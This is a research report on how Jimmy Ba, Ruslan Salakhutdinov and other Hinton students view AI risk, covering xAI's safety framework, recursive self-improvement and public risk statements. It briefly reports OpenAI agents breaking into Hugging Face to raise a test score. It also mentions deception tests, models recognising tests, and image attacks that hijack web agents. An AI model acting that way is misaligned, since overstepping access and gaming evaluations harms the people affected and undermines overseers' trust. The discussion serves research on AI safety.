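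Ba and Diederik Kingma, then a doctoral student in Amsterdam, published a solution called Adam in 2014. At each step, Adam does the following for every weight, where g is the current gradient and t is the number of steps so far:

1. It updates a running average of the gradient: m = 0.9 × (old m) + 0.1 × g.
2. It updates a running average of the squared gradient: v = 0.999 × (old v) + 0.001 × g².
3. Both averages start at zero, which makes them too small at first, so Adam corrects this bias: m̂ = m ÷ (1 − 0.9ᵗ) and v̂ = v ÷ (1 − 0.999ᵗ).
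4. It subtracts α × m̂ ÷ (√v̂ + ε) from the weight. Here α is the learning rate, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero.

The usual settings are 0.9 and 0.999. If the learning rate is 0.001 and the first gradient is 0.1, then m is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, and v is 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001. The correction divides m by 0.1 and v by 0.001, giving m̂ = 0.1 and v̂ = 0.01. The square root of v̂ is 0.1, so the fraction in the last step is 0.1 ÷ 0.1 = 1, and the weight moves by 0.001, which is the learning rate.

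If the first gradient is 100 instead, m̂ is 100 and √v̂ is also 100, so the scale of the gradient cancels out and the weight again moves by 0.001. Without the bias correction, the first step would be about 0.0032, more than three times as large.

Adam takes full steps when the gradients keep pointing the same way and small ones when they keep changing sign. If the second gradient in the example is −0.1, the running average m̂ falls to about −0.005, while √v̂ stays at 0.1. The weight then moves back by only about 0.00005, a twentieth of its first step.

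*Layer normalisation*, which Ba published with Jamie Ryan Kiros and Hinton in 2016, introduced a way to standardise the outputs of each layer in a network. The method subtracts the average of a layer's outputs from each one and divides by their standard deviation, a measure of spread. Outputs of 2, 4 and 6 become about −1.22, 0 and 1.22, and so would outputs of 20, 40 and 60. The network then rescales the results by amounts it learns in training. Layer normalisation works on one example at a time, whereas an earlier method, batch normalisation, averaged over a group of training examples, which was awkward for sentences of different lengths.

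Layer normalisation and Adam both matter more as models grow. A large language model has dozens of layers, so a slight tendency for numbers to grow or shrink in each one compounds. Gradients also differ greatly in size between parts of the model, and nobody could tune billions of learning rates by hand. Most developers of large language models have used Adam or a close variant, along with layer normalisation or a simplified version of it. Adam's main drawback is the memory it uses, since it stores two extra numbers for every weight.

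### Ba's job at xAI

Musk and Jared Birchall, who runs Musk's family office, incorporated xAI in March 2023, and the company launched that July (Fortune, 2023). Ba was one of its twelve founders. The company's website listed as an adviser Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety. The center had released the 2023 extinction statement that spring, and two of xAI's co-founders signed it. People who took extinction seriously were therefore close to the company from the start, but this is weak evidence of Ba's own views, since he could have joined for the research or the computing power.

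Ba was a core researcher on the Grok series of language models, including Grok 3, and contributed to Grok 4, according to Business Today's *Elon Musk's xAI sees co-founder exit, Jimmy Ba bids farewell* (2026). The only description found of a safety role is in Nolan's Fortune article *X-odus* (2026), where she wrote that Ba "led research and safety efforts at the company" but did not explain what the safety efforts were.

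They could have been about Grok's public behaviour, which caused xAI a lot of trouble in Ba's last year there. Nolan recalls that Grok praised Hitler on X in the summer of 2025 and that, late that year, it flooded the site with sexual images of people who had not consented to them. Or they could have been about catastrophic risks such as biological weapons and loss of control. None of the sources found connects Ba personally to either kind of work, so his title is weak evidence of what he thinks about catastrophic risk.

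### xAI's safety framework

xAI did have a written policy on catastrophic risk while Ba was there. It published a draft in February 2025, a full version in August and a revision in December. None of the people responsible for the policy can be identified from the August and December versions, in which xAI mentions only unnamed "risk owners". These documents are evidence of company policy during Ba's time, and he may have written much of them or none.

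The August 2025 version of xAI's *Risk Management Framework* divides the danger into malicious use and loss of control. For malicious use, it concentrates on attacks that could kill more than 100 people or do over $1 billion of damage, which is far below the scale of the catastrophes Hinton warns about. It breaks the process of making a biological or chemical weapon into stages, such as planning, evading supply controls and acquiring materials. AI-powered filters look for conversations about the critical stages and block the answers.

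xAI set a numerical limit for this risk. Before release, a model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. How much protection that gives depends on whether users can keep trying. If each rewording of a question had an independent 1-in-20 chance of success, someone who tried 14 times would have about a 51% chance of getting an answer. Real attempts aren't independent, and a single answer is a long way from a weapon, but a low failure rate on a test doesn't guarantee much against a patient attacker.

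xAI called exact loss-of-control scenarios "speculative and difficult to precisely specify". It decided to measure tendencies that might make them more likely, mainly deception and flattery. One of its tests, MASK, compares a model's answers when asked neutrally with its answers under pressure to lie. xAI's condition for release was that a model lie in fewer than half of these tests.

The blog post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* calls it "crazy" to treat that result as a sign of acceptable risk. In xAI's defence, MASK puts models under pressure, so a model that fails half the tests doesn't lie in half of its ordinary conversations. But passing is also very weak evidence that people could control a much more capable system, which might behave well because it recognised the test. xAI acknowledged in its framework that models might recognise tests.

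xAI was also soon flexible about the limit. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* points out that the week after publishing the framework, xAI announced a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, with a dishonesty rate of 71.9%. xAI argued that the model had weaker dangerous capabilities than Grok 4 and that few people would use it as a general assistant. The first point is reasonable, but the second is less so, because writing code with little supervision is one of the main abilities an AI would need to improve itself.

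The four versions differ most clearly in their numerical limits:

| Version | Was Ba at xAI? | Numerical limits for release |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 (draft) | Yes | Example figures, with the real ones to follow |
| August 2025 | Yes | Fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions answered; dishonesty below 1 in 2 |
| December 2025 | Yes | The same two limits |
| June 2026 | No | Neither limit appears |

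xAI's (2025) draft gives "X% (e.g. 15%)" as a score limit on a test of practical virology, on which expert virologists averaged 22.1% and the best language models already scored 35.4%. A 15% limit would therefore have required safeguards that made a model answer worse than it could. xAI's (2025) December *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with a new Californian law, is the last version from Ba's time there. It adds a review of risks such as "oversight evasion" before xAI uses a model widely inside the company.

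In its June 2026 framework, xAI (2026) promises to go ahead with a model only if it judges the risks "acceptable". The framework covers more kinds of risk than before, including large-scale manipulation, but it drops the old limits, so outsiders have no number to check a release against. Ba had left more than four months earlier, and there is no evidence that his departure was related to the change.

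The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gave xAI an F in July, down from a D the previous winter, when Ba still worked there. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, had seven experts grade nine AI companies. They found "no evidence of a meaningful safety team" at xAI and called its thresholds "effectively non-binding" because no procedure connected a breach to a decision about release.

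These grades are better evidence about xAI than about Ba. The institute collected evidence until 3 June 2026, so a safety team could have existed under Ba and shrunk after he left. xAI did not complete the institute's survey, and the graders may have missed work that xAI kept private. xAI's worst grade was an F for existential safety, which six of the nine companies received.

In August 2025, xAI said it might publish a survey of employees' predictions about AI and measures of automated AI research, such as the share of its code that its own models wrote. The Future of Life Institute later reported that xAI's evaluations contained no data on AI research and development. Soon after that report, Ba publicly predicted that this kind of automation would take off within a year.

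### The farewell post

Ba announced his departure on 10 February 2026, a day after fellow co-founder Tony Wu announced his. With his departure, half of the twelve founders had left. In his post, Ba described xAI's mission as moving humanity up the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by how much energy they can use (The Decoder, *Half of xAI's co-founders have now left Elon Musk's AI startup*, 2026). He predicted that recursive self-improvement loops would "likely go live in the next 12mo". He also wrote that it was time to "recalibrate my gradient on the big picture", a joke about the gradients that Adam averages.

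In a post quoted by Business Today, Ba wrote that 2026 would be "likely the busiest (and most consequential) year for the future of our species". "Consequential" could describe a year in which AI cured most diseases or one in which people lost control of it, so the line on its own isn't clearly a warning, even from someone who had reportedly led safety efforts. The Decoder read the post as optimistic, referring to "promising prospects".

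In the post, Ba discusses speed and stakes but takes no stance on catastrophic risk. He doesn't say whether he expects the result to be good or bad, how likely a disaster is, or what anyone should do about it.

Other people who expect self-improving AI disagree about these points. Huamani and Ortutay (2026) report in *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* that technology executives say self-improving AI could bring advances in science and medicine. But fears of AI escaping human control led several industry leaders to call for a slowdown in September 2026. A physics professor called full autonomy "the worst idea in the history of humanity", according to the headline of another version of Huamani and Ortutay's article, the Associated Press' *As AI companies get closer to 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026).

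### Why Ba left, and what he has done since

Ba gave no reason for resigning. He thanked Musk, said he was proud of the team and promised to stay close to it as a friend. Reuters' *Two co-founders of Elon Musk's xAI resign, joining exodus* (2026) cited a Financial Times report that his resignation followed tensions within the technical team over demands to improve the performance of xAI's models, as Musk pushed to catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic. Ba did not immediately respond when Reuters asked him about this.

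Il Sole 24 Ore, an Italian newspaper, gives more details from the Financial Times account. Some employees complained of unrealistic expectations about the technical progress promised to Musk. He had recently reviewed the performance of xAI's leaders and reorganised its units. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, had agreed to buy xAI days before Ba left.

The day after Ba's announcement, Musk told staff that xAI would have four main areas: the Grok chatbot, coding, video, and a project to build a software company run by AI agents. "What matters is velocity and acceleration," he said, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Restructures xAI's Teams After Co-Founders Depart* (2026). Safety was not one of the four, though each could have included some safety work.

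The Financial Times account suggests a dispute about performance and speed, not danger. It may be incomplete, and Ba has neither confirmed nor denied it, but no source found indicates that he resigned in protest over safety. Another co-founder, Igor Babuschkin, started an AI safety fund after leaving xAI in August 2025, according to The Decoder.

A few searches found no report of a new job for Ba and no later statement from him about AI risk. Constantin (2026) reports in *Three xAI co-founders launch Epochal to teach AI to predict the future* that three other former co-founders, Guodong Zhang, Zihang Dai and Manuel Kroiss, have started a company that trains AI to predict the future.

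### Ba's forecast against the evidence so far

The twelve months in Ba's prediction end in February 2027. He didn't define what it means for a self-improvement loop to "go live", and whether he is right depends partly on that. It could mean that AI does a large part of the work of building better AI or, more strictly, that AI does the work without people and each generation speeds up the next.

Good evidence supports the first version. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) notes that in May 2026 Anthropic said its model Claude had written 80% of the code the company was adding to its software. By September, Claude was leading 26% of Anthropic's model research and development, according to Huamani and Ortutay. "Leading" meant it could complete most of a task from a brief instruction, with people still supervising.

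METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated in a November 2026 report that Anthropic's models had improved as much in one year as they would have in two years at the earlier rate. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. By that estimate, the pace without AI's help would have been about 1.2 times the earlier rate.

The estimate is uncertain, as METR stressed. Salvaggio adds that Anthropic commissioned the report and removed the evidence METR had found most useful, saying it might help competitors. The company was also about to sell shares to the public, so it had a financial interest in appearing to accelerate. The blogger invertedpassion (2026) raises the same doubts in *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* but still concludes that a crude form of recursive improvement is already happening.

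That conclusion seems right, but one doubling of the pace doesn't show that the loop is self-reinforcing. Automating routine coding might double the speed of research once and then add little more. In a self-reinforcing loop, the faster research would produce AI that sped up research again, and the pace might go from two times the original to four and then eight. Telling these apart would take several more measurements like METR's.

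Ba's forecast came true months before its deadline on the looser meaning, but on the stricter one it had not come true by early December 2026, because people were still supervising the work at Anthropic, the company with the best public evidence.

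## What has Ruslan Salakhutdinov said about Hinton's warnings?

Salakhutdinov has directly addressed the danger of self-improving AI, which Ba left out of his farewell post. In interviews in 2023 and 2025, he called Hinton's argument reasonable but disagreed with him about how much there is to fear. He also gave reasons that can be checked against what AI systems can do now.

### Training a deep network one layer at a time

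When Salakhutdinov started his doctorate, around 2005, researchers struggled to train neural networks with many layers. At each layer, backpropagation multiplies the error signal by the slope of the units' response, which is at most 0.25 for the S-shaped response that most networks then used. With connection strengths of about 1, four layers shrink the signal to at most 0.4% of its original size, so the early layers barely learned.

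Hinton's group got round this by training each layer separately, without labelled examples, before using backpropagation on the whole network. Each layer was a *restricted Boltzmann machine* (RBM), which has a set of visible units that hold the data, such as the pixels of a picture, and a set of hidden units that learn to detect patterns in it. Each unit is either on (1) or off (0). Every combination of visible states v and hidden states h has an "energy":

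E(v, h) = −Σ aᵢvᵢ − Σ bⱼhⱼ − Σ vᵢwᵢⱼhⱼ

Here wᵢⱼ is the strength of the connection between visible unit i and hidden unit j, and the biases aᵢ and bⱼ set how readily each unit turns on. The probability of a combination is proportional to e^(−E), so lowering the energy by 1 makes a combination about 2.7 times as likely. Training lowers the energy of combinations that go with real pictures.

"Restricted" means that visible units connect only to hidden ones, and hidden units only to visible ones. Once the pixels are known, the hidden units therefore have no influence on one another, and a program can calculate each one's probability of being on in a single step:

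p(hⱼ = 1) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x)), where x = bⱼ + Σ vᵢwᵢⱼ

Suppose a hidden unit has a bias of −1 and connections of 2, 1 and −3 to three pixels. If only the first two pixels are on, x is −1 + 2 + 1 = 2 and the unit turns on with probability 0.88. If all three are on, x is −1 and the probability falls to 0.27. The unit detects the first two pixels without the third.

The RBM learns its connections by trying to reproduce its data:

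1. The program shows the RBM a picture and turns the hidden units on or off according to their probabilities.
2. It runs the connections backwards, from the hidden units to the pixels, to get a reconstruction of the picture.
3. It calculates the hidden units again from the reconstruction.
4. It strengthens a connection if its two units are on together more often with real pictures than with reconstructions, and weakens it if they are on together less often.

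If a pixel and a hidden unit are both on for 60% of the real pictures but only 40% of the reconstructions, and the learning rate is 0.1, the connection grows by 0.1 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.02.

After training one RBM, the program uses the states of that RBM's hidden units as the data for the next. In their 2006 *Science* paper, Hinton and Salakhutdinov stacked four RBMs to compress pictures of handwritten digits from 784 pixels to 30 numbers. They then added a mirror image of the stack to turn the 30 numbers back into a picture, and trained the whole network with backpropagation. Backpropagation now worked because the layer-by-layer stage, called *pretraining*, had already brought the connections close to a good solution. The network recovered the digits much more accurately than the standard compression method did when it also used 30 numbers.

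Researchers soon found simpler ways to train deep networks, such as using units whose response has a slope of 1 when active. AlexNet used no pretraining in 2012, and RBMs are now rare. But developers of language models still start by training on unlabelled data, although they train all the layers together to predict the next word. Salakhutdinov's later disagreement with Hinton is partly about how much a model can learn that way.

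### Apple, Meta and web agents

Salakhutdinov spent two years as a postdoc at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology after his doctorate and joined the Toronto faculty in 2011, according to *Ruslan Salakhutdinov*, a biography from the start-up programme Creative Destruction Lab. He had moved to Carnegie Mellon by October 2016, when he became Apple's director of AI research and kept his university post, as Vanian (2016) reported in *Apple Just Hired This Artificial Intelligence Expert*. By 2017 he was speaking publicly about the limits of AI, including how poorly computers remember things compared with people, in a talk that Vanian (2017) covered in *Apple’s Artificial Intelligence Guru Talks About a Sci-Fi Future*.

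He left Apple in 2020. A 2025 speaker biography from the Vector Institute, an AI research centre in Toronto, lists him as a vice-president of research at Meta and a professor at Carnegie Mellon. A paper from April 2026 lists only the Carnegie Mellon post, and the sources found do not show whether he still works for Meta.

That paper is about *web agents*, AI systems that carry out tasks on websites. *Odysseys* (Jang, Koh and colleagues, 2026), with Salakhutdinov as last author, describes a test of 200 long tasks. Many draw on the browsing histories of 248 people in the United States and Britain, who labelled what they had been trying to do. One of the hardest is to plan a trip to all 30 Major League Baseball stadiums, with a real game at each, transport between them and places to stay.

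Each task comes with a checklist of about six requirements, and a separate AI model checks them one at a time from screenshots. This method agreed with human graders 93% of the time on whether an agent had fully completed a task, compared with 75% for an AI judge that gave one overall verdict.

The best model in April, Claude Opus 4.6, met 68.9% of the requirements on average and completed 44.5% of the tasks in full. If it had failed requirements at random, it would have met all six only about 11% of the time (0.689⁶). Its failures were therefore concentrated in tasks that went badly wrong.

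Salakhutdinov also co-authored *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents* (Wu, Shah, Koh et al., 2024), which showed that barely visible changes to one image on a web page could make such an agent pursue an attacker's goal instead of the user's. This is safety research, but it deals with human attackers rather than AI taking control.

### The 2023 interview: "in the optimistic camp"

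In 2023, Salakhutdinov gave the Chinese outlet Tencent News his fullest account of why he disagrees with Hinton. The version found is an abridged English translation on a blogging site, and two searches in Chinese did not find the original. The translation is rough: he complains that language models create "illusions", where he almost certainly said "hallucinations", and the introduction credits him with a method called "pruning", which may be a garbled reference to dropout, a training technique he developed with Hinton and others. His general position is clear, but the exact wording is not very reliable.

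He told Tencent News that AI researchers were splitting into two camps, one fearing that AI could end the human race and the other expecting better medicine and other benefits. He put himself "in the optimistic camp". He said he had probably never met anyone smarter than Hinton, but that AI was not yet at a stage where people needed to worry. One of his biggest concerns at the time was misinformation, because anyone could fake a voice cheaply and would soon be able to do the same with video.

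The interviewer also asked about a *New Yorker* cartoon of robots enslaving humans, which Salakhutdinov had reposted on Twitter with the comment that it basically showed "the situation we're in". He said he was joking, but someone who had seen only the post could easily have thought he was worried about AI.

Salakhutdinov was optimistic mainly because language models predict one word at a time from text. He said they had never seen a video and lacked a model of how the physical world works, which limited what they might be able to do. He thought AI smarter than humans was still a long way off.

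He then summarized Hinton's case fairly. A person needs about twenty years to become very good in a field, while a digital system running on thousands of chips can read the whole internet in days. If this continues, superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) becomes quite likely, and it would bring risks. Salakhutdinov called this "a reasonable argument" and said he did not refute it, but he doubted that models which find patterns in text would make decisions against humans.

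So he accepted that superintelligence would be risky and disagreed mainly about how close it was, which is a narrower disagreement than "optimistic camp" suggests.

### The 2025 interview: dangerous models, but no Skynet

In January 2025 the online magazine *International Policy Digest* published a longer interview with Salakhutdinov, Jacobsen's *Shaping the Future*. He said that Hinton and others were raising the alarm because there was "a non-zero chance these models will become very dangerous", and added, "And I buy that." But he did not buy "the whole Skynet future", by which he meant one where AI systems decide they don't need humans and have full control. Skynet is the AI that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films.

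Fortune quotes Hinton making a similar distinction between people misusing AI and "AI itself becoming a bad actor". Salakhutdinov rejects the outcome in which AI takes over, but he did not say what he thought the "very dangerous" models would do. He may have meant misuse or serious accidents. "Non-zero" is also vague, since it could mean one in a million or Hinton's 10%.

He also hedged his rejection of Skynet, saying it is always hard to predict what will happen in five to ten years. Ten years earlier, he said, people would have expected a robot that unloads a dishwasher to arrive long before a machine that writes well or draws realistic pictures, and the opposite happened. If forecasts are that poor, his own forecast that AI will not take control also deserves less confidence. He seemed to accept this, because he went on to say that "we need to consider everything".

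Salakhutdinov recalled asking Hinton in a private conversation, "Why are you so worried?" By his account, Hinton wanted some resources to go to safety research, and to work on job losses and on making systems more robust. This answer explains what Hinton wants more than why he is worried, but it fits what he says in public. In U of T News' *Why Geoffrey Hinton is worried about the future of AI*, Hinton contrasts the many people improving AI with the few trying to stop it getting out of control. Salakhutdinov told Jacobsen that he agreed, and that safety had never been the priority.

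The transcript also has problems. Salakhutdinov describes people "on the other side" from Hinton who expect superintelligence, and the next sentence reads "we will probably go to the point of existential risk". This makes sense only if the transcriber dropped a "not".

Salakhutdinov appears to have moved modestly towards Hinton's view between the two interviews. In 2023 he said people did not yet need to worry, and by 2025 he accepted that models could become very dangerous and wanted more safety research. This may be mostly a change of emphasis, because he had already granted in 2023 that superintelligence would bring risks, and the interviewers asked different questions. Searches found no later statement from him about catastrophic risk.

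### How well has his argument held up?

Salakhutdinov's 2023 argument can be set out as four premises:

1. Language models learn only from text, by predicting the next word.
2. A system that learns only from text has no model of how the physical world works.
3. A system without such a model cannot become smarter than people.
4. A system that is not smarter than people will not take control from them.

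It follows that language models of this kind will not take control. Salakhutdinov made the argument less formally, and the third premise is stronger than what he said, which was only that models "might" reach a limit.

AI models no longer learn only from text. The agents that Jang and colleagues tested in April 2026 work from screenshots. Ai2, the American non-profit laboratory that published *Introducing MolmoWeb 2*, trains visual web agents with reinforcement learning, as Mnih did with Atari games. In 2025 Salakhutdinov told Jacobsen that he expected future models to use images, video and speech, partly because developers had already used nearly all the text on the internet.

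Reading a screenshot is very different from understanding how objects fall or break, so he could keep a version of his second premise by saying that models have seen the world but have no experience of handling objects. But taking control might not require much physical handling. A system could move money, write software and persuade people without touching anything. Hinton's argument about subgoals requires an AI that can plan and act, and an AI can do both through a computer.

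The third premise also treats "smarter than people" as a single threshold, but AI systems are far better at some tasks than others. *OS-Omni* (2026), a test of AI agents on different kinds of computer, found in November that three leading models outperformed humans on Linux. The best results were still 33.5 percentage points below human performance on iPhones and 25.6 points below on Macs. A system could surpass people at programming or AI research while remaining poor at other tasks. By September 2026, Claude was already leading about a quarter of Anthropic's model research.

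Salakhutdinov also predicted in 2025 that progress would eventually hit a ceiling, with the last 10% or 15% proving hard. He gave no date, so his prediction can't be proven wrong, but METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed is evidence against it so far.

### The reliability reply

Salakhutdinov made a better argument in the 2025 interview, though he was discussing the usefulness of AI rather than its danger. He told Jacobsen that being 80% sure a system will complete a task is not enough, because nobody wants an assistant that gets one flight booking in five wrong. The same point applies to an AI trying to take control. It would presumably have to carry out a long plan against people who would try to stop it, and one bad mistake could expose it.

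Recent tests give this some support. In *OS-Omni*, one agent submitted the same bank transfer twice. A second agent made five confirmed travel bookings but duplicated one and omitted another, which is close to the failure he described. *OSWorld2.0*, another test of computer-using agents, found that agents lost track of constraints, guessed instead of asking the user and didn't check their work.

But reliability has improved quickly, including on his own group's test. In April, GPT-5.4 completed 33.5% of the Odysseys tasks when it used the computer by clicking and typing on the screen. *CUAWright* (2026) reported in October that the same model reached 77.5% when it could operate the computer by writing code. In the same month, *PersonaCUABench* (2026) put the best results at under half of the tasks, which matches the April scores and probably leaves out the newer method. Since the model had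 not changed, much of its unreliability came from the way it had to use the computer.

A success rate of 77.5% is still below the 80% that Salakhutdinov called inadequate, and these tasks took 76 steps on average. If mistakes were independent and any mistake made the task fail, that rate would mean about one mistake in 300 steps. Completing 99% of the tasks would require about one in 7,600, a 25-fold improvement. The improvement needed is probably smaller because agents can notice and correct some of their errors, but a plan lasting months would have far more than 76 steps.

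The unreliability of AI agents therefore gives Salakhutdinov a decent reason to think that AI could not have taken over in 2025, and some reason to doubt that it could at the end of 2026. It also means that early attempts would probably fail visibly and give people a warning. It is a much weaker reason for optimism about the next ten years, the period Hinton is worried about, because companies have strong incentives to make agents reliable and are succeeding. It also offers little protection against misuse, because attacks that work 80% of the time are still very useful to a fraudster.

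### Why his disagreement went largely unnoticed

Salakhutdinov, a well-known researcher, has told interviewers that he disagrees with Hinton, his supervisor, about AI risk. A search of major English-language business coverage is more likely to turn up his job at Apple than this disagreement. His views on Hinton's warnings appeared in a small policy magazine and in a Chinese interview, which is available in English as a rough translation on a blogging site.

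If the search for this group had covered only large newspapers and signed statements, Salakhutdinov would have looked silent and been grouped with Mnih and Graves. A search for a researcher's views should also include small outlets and the languages of the countries where they have worked or lectured, and should trace translations back to the original where possible.

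## Which of Hinton's students and postdocs signed public statements on AI risk?

Of the sixteen researchers on the roster, only Sutskever and LeCun are among the known signers of six prominent statements since 2015, and LeCun is listed only on the mildest. None of the five researchers is listed on any of them. This result is firm for one statement but provisional for the other five, because their available lists of signers are incomplete.

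### What the signers agreed to

| Statement | Date | What a signer accepts | Signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter on robust and beneficial AI | January 2015 | Research on making AI reliable and useful is important and timely | 11,251 |
| Pause letter | March 2023 | AI labs should stop training systems stronger than GPT-4 for at least six months | 31,810 |
| Extinction statement | May 2023 | Reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority | At least several hundred |
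| Red lines call | September 2025 | Governments should agree on enforceable limits for AI by the end of 2026 | More than 300 prominent figures, plus others |
| Superintelligence statement | October 2025 | Nobody should build superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and the public wants it | 134,015 |
| Pacing the Frontier | July 2026 | The US government should support work on tools for slowing automated AI development | More than 1,300 |

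The Future of Life Institute's 2015 letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, made very few claims that an AI researcher would dispute. Its signers agreed that AI was progressing steadily, that its effect on society would probably grow, and that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". They hoped AI might help end disease and poverty. They mentioned "potential pitfalls" but not extinction or loss of control.

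Prominent signers of the 2015 open letter included Hinton, LeCun, Sutskever and Jensen Huang, the Nvidia chief who later quarrelled with Hinton over the size of the danger. The institute's page is dated October 2015, but *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (Galef, 2015) announced the letter on 11 January of that year, more than eight years before Hinton left Google. Since Hinton, LeCun and Huang all signed it, a signature is not a public stance on catastrophic risk and did not mean the signer would later be alarmed.

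The 2023 extinction statement comes closest to a pure judgement about how serious the danger is. Its signers put extinction from AI in the same class as pandemics and nuclear war, without proposing a remedy. The organisers kept it short on purpose. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* explains that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that the organisers wanted to open up discussion. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Statement on AI extinction signed by AGI labs, top academics* gave the blunter reason that a longer statement is more likely to include something people disagree with.

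The security expert Bruce Schneier signed the one-sentence statement, then partly retracted his support on his blog, explaining that he had focused on the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war and not on the word "extinction". His case is a reason to treat a signature as weaker evidence of someone's views than a statement in their own words.

Salakhutdinov's interviews show how much the timing of a petition could matter. In 2023, when the statement came out, he thought people did not need to worry yet, which is hard to reconcile with making the risk a global priority. By 2025, his position was fairly close to what the signers had endorsed.

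The other four statements include a demand for action, which someone worried about AI risk might reject. The pause letter is the clearest case. According to the Future of Life Institute, its signers wanted every AI lab to "immediately" stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. According to *Ai risk warning 22 word statement google deepmind openai*, a news article reposted by techyes, some critics thought the letter overstated the risk, while others agreed about the risk but not the remedy. Neither group signed the letter, although they disagree with each other about the danger.

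Unlike the extinction statement, the Global Call for AI Red Lines lists many dangers, including engineered pandemics, disinformation, the manipulation of children, mass unemployment, human rights violations and the growing difficulty of keeping AI under human control. Someone could therefore sign it mainly out of concern about jobs or children. The organisers gave examples of red lines, such as a ban on letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons, but left the limits to later talks between scientists and diplomats, so signers endorsed the idea of limits without knowing what they would be.

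The superintelligence statement is the most demanding of the six. Its signers called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that the work would be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in", according to the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*. Hinton signed it, although he does not advocate stopping AI development. The two positions are compatible if the ban covers only superintelligence, but it would be hard to say which work counts as developing it. A former student could share all of Hinton's fears and still think such a ban unworkable.

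### Statements from 2026

Pacing the Frontier is the 2026 statement most relevant to Hinton's former students because it was written for people who build AI. It appeared on 28 July, shortly after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the break-in led OpenAI to pause its model training.

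The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted by SmarterX, a company that runs a podcast on AI. They asked only for the means to slow development, so a researcher who did not want a slowdown yet could still sign.

Some signers went much further in the comments they published alongside their names. Axios reported that Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the coming acceleration to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction". Others took different views, and The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* concluded from the comments that signing did not mean agreement.

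The statement drew 1,134 signatures on its first day. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reports that all of these signers worked at companies building frontier models. The total passed 1,200 the next day, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026), and it later passed 1,300. Sutskever signed as head of his company, Safe Superintelligence. University professors with no company post and people between jobs were outside the statement's scope. This may have ruled out Ba, who had left xAI in February and has no reported new employer, and perhaps Salakhutdinov, if he no longer worked for Meta.

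Signers could also withhold their names. akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a copy of the first day's list, shows 867 named signers and 267 anonymous ones, almost a quarter of the total. Google had 191 signers, about 45 of whom would be anonymous if its staff withheld their names at the same rate as everyone else. Even a complete copy of the public list could therefore not rule out that a Google employee such as Ghahramani signed.

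In September 2026, Hinton, Bengio and scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic published a warning that automating AI research could set off an "intelligence explosion" and urged governments to act, according to Stan (2026) in *The window for action may close*. In November, the Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) attacked only Anthropic. It is a poor test of anyone's views on risk, since a person could fear self-improving AI and still think it unfair or unwise to single out one company.

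### Who on the roster signed

"List incomplete" in this table means that the available names do not settle whether a person signed.

| Statement | Names available | Signed | Everyone else on the roster, including the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 letter | Prominent signers only | LeCun, Sutskever | List incomplete |
| Pause letter | No reliable list | Nobody confirmed | List incomplete |
| Extinction statement | Several hundred, then a break | Sutskever | List incomplete |
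| Red lines call | Full list | Nobody | Not found |
| Superintelligence statement | A few prominent signers | Nobody confirmed | List incomplete |
| Pacing the Frontier | A few prominent signers | Sutskever | List incomplete |

The Global Call for AI Red Lines is the only statement for which the whole roster can be checked. Its *Individual Signatories* list ranges from heads of AI companies to schoolteachers, but none of the sixteen is on it or among the prominent signers on the main page. A few signers share only a surname with someone on the roster. For example, Veronica Dahl, a retired professor in British Columbia, is not Hinton's student George Dahl, and Jared Brown, who runs the organisation Global Shield, is not Peter Brown.

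Mistaken identity would be a much bigger problem with the superintelligence statement. It had almost 65,000 signatures soon after its release, when the Future of Life Institute published *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*, and now has more than twice that many. Many signers are members of the public, and they could easily include a different Alex Graves or Peter Brown. A matching name would count as evidence only if the job or university also matched.

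The extinction statement matters most here, but the longest list of signatories found cuts off at a "Show More" button. Sutskever is near the top, and none of the five is among the several hundred visible names. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* reported that LeCun had not signed when the statement came out. In its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the Center for AI Safety noted that no leaders from Meta, where he worked, had signed.

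Their absence from the visible names does not establish that they did not sign. The best-known people generally come first, and a vice-president at Google DeepMind or a co-inventor of Adam would be expected to rank above many of the visible signers, but the order is not strictly by fame. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist whom the Future of Life Institute had listed among its prominent signers in 2015, appears very close to the break.

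The Center for AI Safety also kept adding names to its *Statement on AI Risk* after the launch. An archived copy from 31 May 2023, the day after the launch, lacks several people who appear in the longer one, including Bill Gates and the xAI co-founders Igor Babuschkin and Tony Wu. A late signer could be anywhere on the list, including after the break. The five probably did not sign, but the evidence is too weak to state this as fact about any of them.

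Three other signers have links to Hinton that are easy to overstate:

- Chris Maddison, now a professor at Toronto, started working with Hinton as an undergraduate, which does not make him Hinton-trained in the sense used here.
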